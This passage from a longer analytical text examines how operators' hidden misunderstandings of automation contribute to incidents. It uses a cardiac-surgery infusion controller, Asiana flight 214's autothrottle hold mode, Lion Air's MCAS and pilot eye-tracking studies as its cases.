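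In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods (1994) reconstructed an incident during a coronary bypass operation. The patient's systolic blood pressure had risen above 160, so the physicians used an infusion device to give 10 drops per minute of sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure. When the device sounded an alarm, they checked the tubing, found a closed valve, opened it and restarted the device. The alarm soon sounded again with the same message.

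By then the blood pressure was falling, so the drug no longer seemed necessary, and one of the physicians pressed "off". But the pressure kept falling, to below 60. The physicians looked for a cause, saw that the controller was off, and ruled it out.

Earlier that day, someone had assembled the device in a way that let fluid run straight through. At first, only the closed valve held the drug back. When the physicians opened the valve, the drug poured through in a continuous stream. Since a stream doesn't form separate drops, the device detected no flow, just as it had when the valve was closed. Pressing "off" cut the power but left the tubing open.

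| What the drug was doing | What the device indicated | What the physicians concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Not flowing, because the valve was closed | Alarm: no drops detected | No drug is reaching the patient (correct) |
| Running freely after they opened the valve | The same alarm | No drug is reaching the patient (wrong) |
| Still running after they pressed "off" | Device off | The device cannot be the cause (wrong) |

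The 250-millilitre bag would have lasted more than eight hours at the rate the physicians had chosen, if 20 drops make a millilitre, as in many drip sets. It was nearly empty when they discovered the problem.

The physicians might have seen the drug running, but the sensor blocked their view of the drip chamber and an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag. The tubes of the five controllers were also hard to trace. The physicians noticed the bag only when they were hanging another, of a drug to raise the blood pressure. Meanwhile, they had treated the low pressure correctly without knowing its cause, and the patient suffered no lasting harm.

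These physicians were fairly experienced with the device, but they mistakenly believed that "off" meant no drug could flow. As long as the device was assembled correctly, they would probably have seen nothing to contradict this. When the rare situation came, the evidence from the device was misleading, and they had little attention left to question it because their patient was in danger.

The physicians' decision to rule out the device is good evidence of what they believed, although the case includes no confidence ratings from which to calculate a calibration score. It is a single case, but other incidents in the series also involved an unintended flow of drug that the physicians did not trace to the device.

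Observing the controllers in ordinary use revealed other gaps. Physicians did not know that the device overshot its target at slow rates, or that its control became erratic while they moved a patient. Alarms were very common, and one problem could produce several different messages, depending on modes that the device did not display. After repeated alarms, a physician could hardly tell whether the patient had received any of the drug during that time.

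The alarms were most frequent when patients were coming off the heart-lung machine, which was also when the physicians were busiest. The physicians had to silence each alarm, restart the device and get back to the patient, so they had little time to learn from the alarms how the device behaved.

The operators did know that they could set the device up wrongly, and they took precautions, but these were largely ineffective. Knowing that a mistake is possible doesn't help much if it looks like something else when it happens.

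Later "smart" pumps compare the programmed dose with limits stored for each drug. The case report *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event with Smart...* describes uncontrolled flow from such a pump after someone loaded the tubing wrongly. A limit on the programmed dose does not, by itself, stop fluid from running through tubing that the pump is not controlling.

### Why designers and trainers hear so little

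Hidden gaps also affect what an organisation knows about its equipment. Woods and colleagues warn that poor calibration can lead operators to under-report their problems with badly designed technology.

In the imaginary airline of 1,000 pilots described earlier, a rare situation exposes the gap to a pilot about 50 times a year. If one in ten of these pilots reports it, the airline receives five reports a year. A trainer might reasonably think that only five pilots had been confused, when most of the 1,000 have the same gap.

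An investigation after an incident may not correct the impression, because an operator with a wrong belief can give an honest but misleading account. The physicians in the bypass operation could truthfully have told an investigator that they had switched the controller off. If nobody had noticed the nearly empty bag, the investigator might have looked for the cause in the patient's heart.

Operators also protect everyone else from their equipment's faults. Their organisations hold them responsible for operating it correctly, even when it suits the work badly, so they find ways to get the job done. Managers see successful operations and have little reason to ask how much effort operators put into avoiding the difficult functions.

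Designers may then become overconfident for much the same reasons as operators. Woods and colleagues question whether designers gather feedback on how a new device changes people's work. Designers are short of time and attached to their own idea of how the device should help, so they may not look for evidence against that idea. They also tend to design around routine cases. The designer learns as little from a device that does well in those cases as the examiner would from the operator who got 15 of the 16 routine questions right.

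An operator may know that he misunderstood the equipment but not report it because he expects blame, has no time to write a report, or thinks that nobody else would make the same mistake. Counting reports alone is not enough to distinguish these operators from those who never noticed their misunderstanding.

Surveys are also of some use, since 45% of the pilots who replied to Sarter and Woods admitted to gaps in their knowledge. This counts against the claim that pilots in general think their knowledge is complete. But pilots who admit to gaps may still not suspect that one of them concerns the autothrottle. Trainers can act on the features that pilots name. Beyond those, a general awareness of having gaps is useful mainly if it makes pilots more cautious when the aircraft does something odd.

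Colleagues may notice gaps in an operator's knowledge that the operator does not. In their 1994 chapter, Cook and Woods mention a physician who described another as "often wrong but never in doubt", and they take the remark as a sign that people in the field may recognise poor calibration. A first officer who watches a captain confidently press the wrong button learns something about the captain's knowledge that the captain could not have reported on a questionnaire.

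## What happens when the rare situation arrives?

A rare situation may expose a knowledge gap that neither the operator nor a colleague found beforehand. The operator then has to work out what the automation is doing while keeping the aircraft, car or patient safe. Most of these episodes probably end without harm, but investigators mainly study the few that end in accidents.

### Diagnosing the machine while controlling it

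In a rare situation, operators often start with a method that has always worked before. In Javaux's example, a pilot presses the altitude hold button on final approach, but the aircraft keeps descending. He can press the button again, try another mode or fly by hand. Meanwhile, he has to keep the aircraft on a safe path, answer the controller and work out why the button did nothing.

A pilot may not have time to diagnose the problem. An aircraft 500 feet above the ground and descending at 1,000 feet per minute will hit the ground in 30 seconds. Taking control first and looking for the cause later is usually sensible, but it can leave the automation partly engaged, in a state the pilot doesn't understand. Once the aircraft seems to be flying normally, the pilot has little reason to investigate further.

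*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, a review of research on surprise and decision making, proposes that "frames", or previously learned knowledge structures, guide what pilots perceive and do. A wrong frame can therefore mislead a pilot about where to look and what to do, much as the word "off" led the physicians to rule out the infusion controller. The review illustrates this model with accidents and incidents but does not test it.

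Startle, unlike surprise, is a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. A knowledge gap can become dangerous during a slow change that startles no one, such as a gradual loss of airspeed.

### Latent failures

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) argued that several then-recent disasters began with latent human failures, the dormant weaknesses mentioned earlier. These failures were present long before anyone could have recognised an emergency, and each disaster occurred only when many causes coincided.

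A pilot can go years misunderstanding how the 737's autothrottle works during takeoff. The mistake matters only if he has to stop below 64 knots and doesn't hold the thrust levers back by hand.

Reason focused mainly on decisions by designers and managers. In his account, operators often only trigger weaknesses that those decisions created. An operator's knowledge gap may also come from an earlier decision, such as leaving a condition out of a manual or a situation out of a training course. Everyone who learns from that manual or course can then acquire the same gap, and two pilots who share a gap are unlikely to catch each other's mistake.

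### Asiana flight 214: too high and too fast

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana hit the seawall at the end of a runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces long passages from the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was learning the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flying hours, but only 33.5 hours of airline flying on this aircraft. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours on the 777 and was supervising a trainee for the first time. A first officer sat behind them as an observer.

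The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope was out of service. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB slides on the investigation, the trainee had flown visual approaches without a glideslope in the 777 only in the simulator, and he felt stressed about it. Pilots in general make such approaches often enough, but the situation was rare for him on this aircraft.

A controller told the Asiana crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the airport. The crew let the aircraft drift above the normal descent path, and at five miles it was about 400 feet too high. Test pilots who later tried to continue the approach from that point in a simulator found it difficult to stabilize the aircraft by 500 feet, and impossible without descending faster than Asiana's rules allowed. So the crew was already in trouble before any gap in their knowledge of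 the automation affected the flight.

As a normal precaution, the trainee had set the mode control panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. Less than a minute later, wanting to descend faster, he selected flight level change, the 777's counterpart of the 737's level change mode. The aircraft had descended in this mode without difficulty a few minutes earlier. But the mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude set on the panel, and the aircraft was now below that altitude, so the thrust levers moved forward and the nose began to rise.

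About three seconds later, the trainee disconnected the autopilot. He pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. This stopped the climb but also left the aircraft without automatic control of its speed.

### Why nothing was holding the speed

A pilot or a computer can control an aircraft's speed by changing the thrust or by raising and lowering the nose. In the 777's speed mode, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold the target speed. In flight level change mode, the autopilot holds the speed by raising and lowering the nose, and the autothrottle supplies the thrust for the climb or descent.

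If a pilot overrides the levers in flight level change, the autothrottle enters hold mode. It cuts power to the motors that move the levers, and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. The same thing happens in an ordinary descent when the levers reach idle. This works well with the autopilot on, because the autopilot lowers the nose if the aircraft gets too slow.

But the trainee had disconnected the autopilot and was using the nose to aim for the runway. The autothrottle was in hold mode, so he also had to maintain the speed, though he did not know it.

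The crew came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle returns to speed mode if both pilots' flight directors are off at the same time. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Both pilots later said the instructor, who was monitoring, had done this, but the recorded data showed he had switched off only the trainee's. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have maintained the approach speed of 137 knots if both had been off at once.

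This habit could keep a gap hidden, because a pilot who always switched both flight directors off would regain speed control without knowing he had lost it, and would learn nothing about hold mode.

### The last 84 seconds

The table covers the flight from the moment the trainee selected flight level change. The times before impact come from the clock times in the NTSB passages. The first three heights are measured from sea level, and the rest from the surface beneath the aircraft.

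| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | The trainee selects flight level change |
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | He disconnects the autopilot; four seconds later the levers reach idle and the autothrottle enters hold mode |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | He sets the target speed to 137 knots |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is still 243 feet above the normal path |
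| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed matches the target, but the levers are still at idle |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | The aircraft is slightly below the path |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four lights beside the runway show red, meaning much too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The speed reaches its lowest value |
| 0 | – | 106 | The aircraft hits the seawall |

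For about 42 seconds after the autothrottle entered hold mode, the trainee had no obvious reason to doubt his belief that it was controlling the speed. The aircraft was flying faster than its target speed, so an autothrottle in speed mode would also have kept the levers at idle. At 500 feet the speed was exactly right, and the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was only slightly high.

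At that point, the engines were also turning at 24% when they should have been at about 56%, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing, but they continued.

From there the speed fell below the target and the levers did not move. The instructor noticed about 17 seconds later, at roughly 200 feet, and thought the autothrottle might not be working. Another 11 seconds passed before he pushed the levers forward, which left seven seconds for the engines to respond. In the NTSB's tests, a climb begun 11 seconds before impact, about four seconds earlier than the crew acted, would probably have cleared the seawall.

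In the meantime, the trainee had pulled back on the control column. Lacagnina writes that when the instructor said "it's low", the trainee apparently took him to mean the aircraft's height. Pulling back would have been a reasonable correction if the autothrottle had been adding thrust to hold the speed, but with the levers at idle, it slowed the aircraft further.

### What the trainee thought would happen

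The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. He said that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would resume control when the pilot let go. He thought it didn't matter whether he had selected flight level change, because he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was "always working".

He also expected it to add power by itself if the speed fell to a minimum, as a protective function does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain. The 777 has a similar feature, but it does not operate in hold mode. The trainee's knowledge had a bug, in the sense used earlier, which seems to have come partly from the A320. He gave the wrong account even when investigators asked him directly, so his knowledge was wrong and not just inert.

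It is less clear that the gap was hidden from him. When investigators asked, he said he was not confident in his understanding of the automation and needed to study more. He may have known he had gaps without suspecting this one. But he said this after the crash, when most people would have been modest, so his answer is weak evidence of how confident he was beforehand.

Other people at Asiana had the same misunderstanding. Investigators asked four instructors what the autothrottle would do if a pilot selected flight level change in much the same situation and then pulled the levers back. Two correctly answered that it would enter hold mode. One said the levers would move forward again when the pilot released them, and one did not know what mode it would be in. The airline's chief 777 pilot knew that hold mode gave no protection against low speed. He said Boeing's manual included this but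 Asiana's training did not, and he had assumed the pilots knew it.

The trainee may even have heard about the problem. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that a ground instructor told investigators he had warned a class that included the trainee. The instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly", although the autothrottle was working as Boeing had designed it. Investigator Roger Cox said that Asiana had neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about the behaviour.

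The instructor in the cockpit had not noticed that the trainee had selected flight level change, or that the display showed "HOLD". He would have expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed even if he had understood hold mode perfectly, so we can't tell from his actions whether he shared the trainee's knowledge gap.

### Who was responsible for the gap?

The NTSB attributed the loss of automatic speed control to the trainee's "faulty mental model" of the automation, but it also listed the systems' complexity and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors. It concluded that a simpler design and better training could both help prevent such errors.

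Asiana and Boeing divided responsibility between the crew and the aircraft differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), Asiana argued that the design had misled the pilots into thinking the autothrottle was maintaining the speed, and that the aircraft lacked an adequate warning. The airline also conceded that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed and altitude. Boeing maintained that the autothrottle supports the crew but does not replace it (Claims Journal, 2014). John Cashman, chief pilot of the 777 programme, told the NTSB that the crew was "ultimately responsible" for safety.

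The design of the 777's low-speed alert supports part of Asiana's complaint. Its designers had intended it mainly for cruise, where a pilot has height to spare. On this approach it sounded 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB suggested that an alert for landing might also need to account for the aircraft's height and engine response time.

In a partly dissenting statement, NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt argued that misunderstandings of hold mode were fairly common. He cited a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot with 500 hours on the 777. In 2010, while flying a Boeing 787 with nearly the same autothrottle logic, the pilot was alarmed to find that the autothrottle did not maintain speed. After he and European officials raised concerns, Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals.

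Sumwalt said that nothing was done for the 777. That may be too strong, because a simulator instructor told investigators that he had learned about the missing protection from a 2012 update to the 777 manual. But he had been training Asiana's pilots since 2006, so he had taught them for about six years before learning about it.

### Lion Air flight 610: a gap no pilot could have closed

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). The crew had been struggling with software that their manuals did not mention.

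The software, called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was supposed to help prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift, by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. On this flight the sensor gave wrong readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall.

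PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of Indonesia's transport safety committee as saying that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included information about MCAS. He also called the feature's design and certification inadequate.

At Asiana, the facts about hold mode were in a manual, and some instructors knew them. A Lion Air pilot could have memorised his manual and practised every method in it without learning that MCAS existed. Years of flying older 737s could not have taught him about it either, because those aircraft lacked the software. He could discover it from experience only by being on board when it activated. The manufacturer had created this gap, which had nothing to do with the pilot's repertoire of methods.

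Boeing mistakenly assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that this assumption followed FAA guidance. The Lion Air pilots took longer. According to the Indonesian report, the malfunction led to events that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

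Even so, a crew could evidently survive an MCAS failure without knowing about the system. *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, in The Phnom Penh Post, reports that the crew on the aircraft's flight before the crash also had trouble controlling it, and that maintenance staff had not caught the miscalibrated sensor. That flight, from Bali, reached Jakarta. An Indonesian aviation expert quoted by Global News called it "very lucky".

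### Reading backwards from an accident

Accidents like these show that knowledge gaps can matter, but they can also make a gap look more decisive than it was. This is partly because of hindsight bias: once we know an outcome, we tend to see it as more predictable. Anyone who reads the table of the Asiana approach knows to watch the airspeed column, but the crew had to pick out that number from a display full of others while they set the flaps, ran a checklist and asked for permission to land.

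Their decision to continue below 500 feet looks reckless only in retrospect. The NTSB noted that crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to a landing. If this aircraft had landed safely too, investigators would probably never have asked the trainee what he thought hold mode did.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) compared two explanations, one that judges an individual pilot's thinking against a standard and one based on how people make sense of events together with their colleagues and equipment. Data from a field survey of pilots fitted the second explanation well. The trainee's reading of the situation was reasonable for most of the landing approach, and an investigator who uses the second explanation will ask why it made sense to him as well as where it was wrong.

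The other difficulty is that several causes combined, so picking out the knowledge gap as the cause of this crash would be arbitrary. If the aircraft had been on the normal path at five miles, the trainee would not have needed to select flight level change. If the altitude set on the panel had been below the aircraft, the mode would not have started a climb. Watching the airspeed, switching off both flight directors or abandoning the landing at 500 feet would probably also have prevented the crash. Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a catastrophe requires multiple failures.

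The gap also contributed to another of the failures. William Bramble, who led the human performance investigation with Cox, explained that people look where they expect to find something important. The crew paid less attention to the speed because they believed that the autothrottle was controlling it. Fatigue and a heavy workload made this worse.

To find out how much a gap raises the risk of an accident, we would also have to know how many crews have the same gap and land safely. Suppose half of all 777 crews misunderstood hold mode. Investigators would expect to find the misunderstanding in about half of 777 accidents, even if it had never contributed to one. But if 40% of crews in accidents had the misunderstanding and only 10% of other crews did, crews with it would have accidents at six times the rate of crews without it.

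In the review mentioned earlier, over 40% of the accidents involved some lack of knowledge. But accident reports give this percentage only for crews who had accidents, so we can't tell from it alone how much the missing knowledge raised the risk.

When a crew recovers, the event is seldom recorded. The FAA test pilot encountered the same behaviour that the Asiana crew did, noticed it in time, and then reported his concern. The ground instructor who warned his class had reportedly encountered it three times, but those episodes came to light through the investigation of the crash. No one knows how many other encounters went unrecorded.

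### How most automation surprises end

Surveys can catch some of the events that accident investigations miss. In *Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Hurts questioned a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots each reported about three surprises a year, and these rarely had serious consequences. In less than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed, the surprise led to an "undesired aircraft state", meaning a position, speed or configuration that reduces the aircraft's margin of safety.

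If the reviewed cases were typical, an automation surprise would put a pilot in an undesired state less than once every three years. The imaginary airline of 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 reports of surprises a year, and fewer than 300 of them would involve an undesired state. There would be fewer separate events than reports, because both pilots in a cockpit may report the same one.

These figures suggest that pilots usually regain control of the situation, whether or not they understand what happened. Accidents are therefore a poor guide to the typical surprise. But the survey could not include pilots who died in accidents, so it misses the worst outcomes.

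## Is the trouble missing knowledge, missed signals or poor design?

The trainee captain on Asiana flight 214 did not know what hold mode did. A captain who did know might still have let the speed fall, because he was too busy to think of it or never read the word "HOLD" on the display. A different design might have kept the speed up or warned him sooner, whatever he knew.

This kind of failure has at least four possible explanations: the operator lacks the knowledge, has it but does not use it, misses the signal, or has a badly designed machine. These can look identical from the outside. A single definition of mode confusion, quoted by Rosenkrans, covers two different problems. A crew may believe the automation is in a different mode from its actual one, or may not fully understand how it behaves in certain modes.

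### When the knowledge was never there

The best evidence for missing knowledge comes from questions that operators get wrong when they have time to think. Thirteen of the twenty 737-300 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. The experimenters asked them while the simulator was standing still, with no misleading display or distracting emergency.

In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000), who worked on human factors at Boeing, listed the gaps in pilots' knowledge that the company already considered established. Pilots poorly understood how the automation manages the vertical path, had no strategy for choosing a mode, and had a weak sense of where the "traps" lie. He wrote that they had a limited set of procedures but no underlying mental model for reasoning about the system.

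If missing knowledge is the main trouble, an operator who gets the question wrong should usually get the task wrong too. Teaching him the rule should help, but a larger or brighter mode label should not, because he doesn't know what the label means.

But a wrong answer doesn't prove that knowing the fact would have changed what the operator did, since some people who can recite the fact fail anyway.

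### The fluid loss an anaesthetist missed

Woods and colleagues describe an anaesthetist who seems to have been in that position. The case does not depend on automation, so it shows inert knowledge more or less in isolation.

An elderly patient arrived at hospital with a painful, blue arm that had no pulse. A blood clot in a main artery threatened the limb. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure, had survived a heart attack and bypass surgery, and showed signs of worsening heart failure. Blood oxygen was too low, and glucose was 800, several times the normal value. Emergency room staff gave insulin and a diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove more water from the body.

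Surgeons then removed the clot under local anaesthesia, while the anaesthetist provided sedation and looked after the patient's breathing and circulation. The blood pressure was 210/120, so he started a nitroglycerine drip to lower it. The oxygen saturation was only 88%, and he tried one method after another until pure oxygen from the anaesthesia machine raised it to the high 90s. The blood pressure stayed at about 200/100, so he added a second drug, nifedipine. Over the next ten minutes the upper figure fell to 90, much lower than he intended. He reduced the nitroglycerine and it rose to 140.

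All this time the patient was producing a lot of urine, because a very high glucose level makes the kidneys pass more water and the diuretic added to the loss. The anaesthetist apparently believed that the patient's blood vessels held too much fluid, when they held too little. This shortage is probably why the blood pressure dropped so far when the second drug took effect, and it probably also put more strain on a heart that was already short of oxygen.

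The surgeons removed the clot, and the patient survived. Blood tests later showed that the patient had a heart attack during a period that included both the emergency room and the operation, so nobody can say whether the missed fluid loss caused it.

Anaesthetists who reviewed the case soon afterwards thought that the glucose, the diuretic and the urine together should have made their colleague ask about the patient's fluid. They also thought he should probably have given more fluid and measured the effect with a catheter passed through the heart. After the incident he could explain how all these things were related, but he had not put them together during the operation.

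Woods and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A person may know each fact but never have needed to combine them, or may be too busy to recognise the pattern. The anaesthetist was dealing with several problems at once, and he did treat the low oxygen and the high pressure, which both showed up as abnormal readings. No reading in the account showed the fluid loss as a single number. Someone who blames equipment for most failures could therefore blame it for this one too.

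The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because his later explanation shows what he knew once he had the outcome to prompt him. The reviewers also knew the outcome, which may be why they found the warning signs obvious. The delay was shorter in the abandoned takeoff, where three of the twenty pilots (15%) left out the autothrottle but supplied the missing step a moment later when the experimenters asked about it, though the question was a strong hint.

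An operator with inert knowledge should pass an oral examination but fail the task. A reminder that contains no new information should be enough to correct the mistake, and another lecture on the same rule should help little.

### Where pilots look

Perhaps many operators understand the automation well enough but don't notice what it is doing. If so, those who looked at the relevant display should mostly have acted correctly. Researchers can check this by using an eye tracker to record where operators look.

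Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens studied pilots of the Boeing 747-400 and published findings in 2001 and 2007. Mumaw had described the set-up before the team analysed its data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. An experimenter played the other pilot. Air traffic control changed the runway, altitudes and speeds, so the pilots had to keep re-establishing the modes they wanted. The experimenters also artificially altered the mode labels at three points to see whether the pilots noticed. After the flight, each pilot took a test of their mental model of the automation.

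The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the displays showing what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the automation made without a command. According to *Eye tracking in the cockpit* (2014), a review of the field for Canada's defence research agency, pilots tend to spend more time on displays whose information changes often. This is a sensible reason for at least part of the pattern, since a mode label may stay the same for an hour.

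### Looking at the label and leaving it alone

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report figures for one event in the 747 flight that let us compare where the pilots looked with what they did. Vertical navigation on this aircraft has several submodes. In "VNAV PTH" the aircraft follows its calculated path and starts down at the planned point, whereas in "VNAV ALT" it does not descend when it gets there. The experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during cruise.

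Four of the twenty pilots made sure they had the right submode before the descent point. Of the other sixteen, nine had looked at the wrong label and done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not understand why it had not descended.

That leaves seven pilots who failed without a recorded look at the label, so not looking can explain at most seven of the sixteen failures. If all four successful pilots looked, then thirteen looked and four of them acted.

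These figures allow a rough comparison of remedies. If a new display had made all twenty pilots look at the label, but those who looked were no more likely to act than before, about six would have succeeded (20 × 4/13) instead of four. If instead everyone who already looked had understood the label and acted on it, thirteen would have succeeded. In this event, then, most of the trouble came after the pilots had looked at the label. The figures come from one event and twenty people, so they may not hold for others.

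The nine pilots who looked and did nothing are harder to classify. They may not have known how VNAV ALT differs from VNAV PTH, or they may have known but not thought of it. They may also have looked at the label without taking in which submode it named, since both begin with the same four letters. Mumaw and Billman leave open whether these pilots were unaware of the submode or did not understand it.

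Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that gaps in pilots' mental models of complex modes contributed to some of the monitoring failures, as did the difficulty of observing what the automation was doing. They did not claim that better knowledge would have prevented every missed change.

### What a camera cannot record

Pilots' minds sometimes wander during monitoring, which contributes to missed routine callouts, according to research by Casner and Schooler that Mumaw and Billman cite. People can also look straight at something and not see it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a "gorilla" walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman think something similar happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, when a visual check of the flaps before takeoff did not reveal the wrong setting.

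It can also be wrong to assume that pilots missed information because they didn't look at it, since people take in some information through peripheral vision. *Eye tracking in the cockpit* describes an experiment by Fox and colleagues in which each instrument was visible only while the pilot looked directly at it. Both instructors and novices flew worse under this restriction, and the instructors' performance dropped more. They had evidently been getting useful information from instruments they were not looking at. A moving needle is probably easier to pick up this way than a few small letters, but according to the review, researchers still have to find out which kinds of information pilots can use from the edge of their vision.

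So an eye tracker can rule out some explanations in a particular case, but it can't show how the pilot interpreted what was in front of him. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye-tracking data with other evidence, such as what pilots do, what they say aloud during the flight, and how well they answer questions about the modes.

### A failure that appears as an empty space

The glideslope failure in the 737-300 experiment, which some pilots took several minutes to notice, is probably the best evidence for poor design. The pointer and steering bars simply vanished from the main display. A missing symbol is much harder to notice than a new one, particularly on a screen where symbols come and go during normal flight. The 747 experiment included the same kind of failure.

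Advising pilots to look at the display more often would be odd here. They could have reacted to a red "glideslope lost" message without knowing much about radio guidance.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, made the general argument in 1990 that the trouble was inadequate feedback rather than too much automation. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands over control while a fault slowly makes the aircraft harder to keep straight. If a first officer is flying, he will probably remark that he has to correct more and more. An autopilot makes the same corrections silently, so the captain finds out that something is wrong only when it can correct no further. The captain may understand autopilots perfectly well, but he has no way of seeing how much this one is correcting.

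Norman had gone further in 1988. According to Woods and colleagues, he held that an operator's faulty mental model of a device is more likely a sign of poor design that makes the device's workings hard to observe than of any weakness in the operator's mind.

It is reasonable to call a machine badly designed if it is safe only when its operator knows every rule, even if each rule has a good purpose. As Javaux's work on the 737's autopilot suggests, an airliner's automation follows more rules than anyone can be expected to remember, and rare situations give operators little practice with the rules that matter most in them. Sooner or later, someone who doesn't know every rule will therefore operate such a machine. Designers can foresee this when they write the rules, but operators can't know in advance which rule they will be missing.

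Learmount, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, reported on a 1990s review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The review implied that manufacturers and airlines knew exactly what the automation was for and had assumed it would make pilots' work easier, but had not adequately considered the new task of managing it.

If poor design is the main trouble, people with very different training and experience should fail at the same points, and a better display should improve their performance. The 737-300 results partly fit, since experience gave no major advantage on the glideslope failure. But Sarter and Woods did not repeat the failure with a better display, so they could not show how much it would help.

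People who blame poor design also tend to overlook how easy it is, after any failure, to think of a message that would have prevented it. A cockpit with all of those messages would be unusable, and the physicians whose infusion controllers alarmed constantly had a similar problem. To test fairly whether design is at fault, a critic has to specify the better display before the failure and then show that it doesn't cause trouble elsewhere.

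### How one problem produces another

These explanations compete less than they seem to, because each kind of failure can cause the others.

Poor feedback prevents learning. Mumaw listed the reasons why pilots find it hard to improve their knowledge on ordinary flights: the aircraft gives too little feedback about what the automation is doing, nobody is there to teach them, and the system is so complex that its behaviour can seem inconsistent. A pilot who sees vertical navigation start one descent and ignore the next, when only three letters on the display distinguish the two, may reasonably conclude that it is unreliable. An examiner who tests him a year later will record this false belief as missing knowledge.

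Poor knowledge also misdirects attention. A pilot who believes the autothrottle always holds the speed has no reason to check whether the label has changed to "HOLD", and if he does see the word, he may find it reassuring. An eye tracker would record his failure as a missed signal. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, fits this account. It found that pilots who completed a set of challenges appeared to look more at the displays with the most relevant information and to shift their attention as the challenge changed, which requires knowing what is relevant. However, the study compared pilots who succeeded with those who didn't, so it can't show whether better knowledge led the successful pilots to look in the right place.

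The two effects can reinforce each other. The pilot doesn't look at the label because he doesn't know it matters, and not looking keeps him from learning that it does. Ordinary flights will not correct this if the label makes a difference only in a rare situation.

Woods draws a more radical conclusion in the paper that opens the 1993 collection by Sarter and Woods. He treats the people, machines and even paper notes in a workplace as a single system that does the thinking. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the pilot or the display was at fault, because the failure arose from how the two worked together. This helps an investigator who would otherwise stop at "pilot error", but it is less useful to an airline that can afford a training course or a new display but not both.

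### Different causes, different remedies

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro argues that automation mostly surprises operators either because their mental models are poor or because they don't know enough about what the automation is doing at that moment. The distinction matters, in his view, because no single remedy can deal with both problems. Pilots need a framework of stored knowledge, and they also have to keep filling it with current information by finding, reading and interpreting the displays.

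A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can easily be wasted. A course on where to look would have done little to help the nine 747 pilots who had already looked at the wrong submode, unless it also taught them what the label implied. The three pilots whose knowledge of the autothrottle was inert did not need to have the autothrottle explained again. A louder alert will get the attention of an operator with a knowledge gap, but he may still not know what to do.

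Cost and time also influence which remedy people choose, so a decision to improve training is not evidence of how much of the trouble comes from missing knowledge. Mumaw said that Boeing needed better training in the short term and that new cockpit designs would take longer to introduce. An airline can rewrite a course within a year but may keep an aircraft for decades, so training may be the sensible place to start even where the display causes most of the trouble.

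### An experiment that could separate them

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test the same people in several ways. They could begin by asking each pilot, some weeks before a simulated flight, what a particular mode will do and how sure they are. Asking just before the flight would act as a reminder. The researchers would also mix the question with many others so that it did not stand out.

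In the simulator, an eye tracker would record whether the pilot looked at the mode label. Each group of pilots would fly with a different display, because a pilot who has met the problem once will be ready for it the next time. One group would have the ordinary display. A second would have a more conspicuous label, for example a flashing one, with no added information. A third would see the consequence in plain words, such as "will not descend at planned point".

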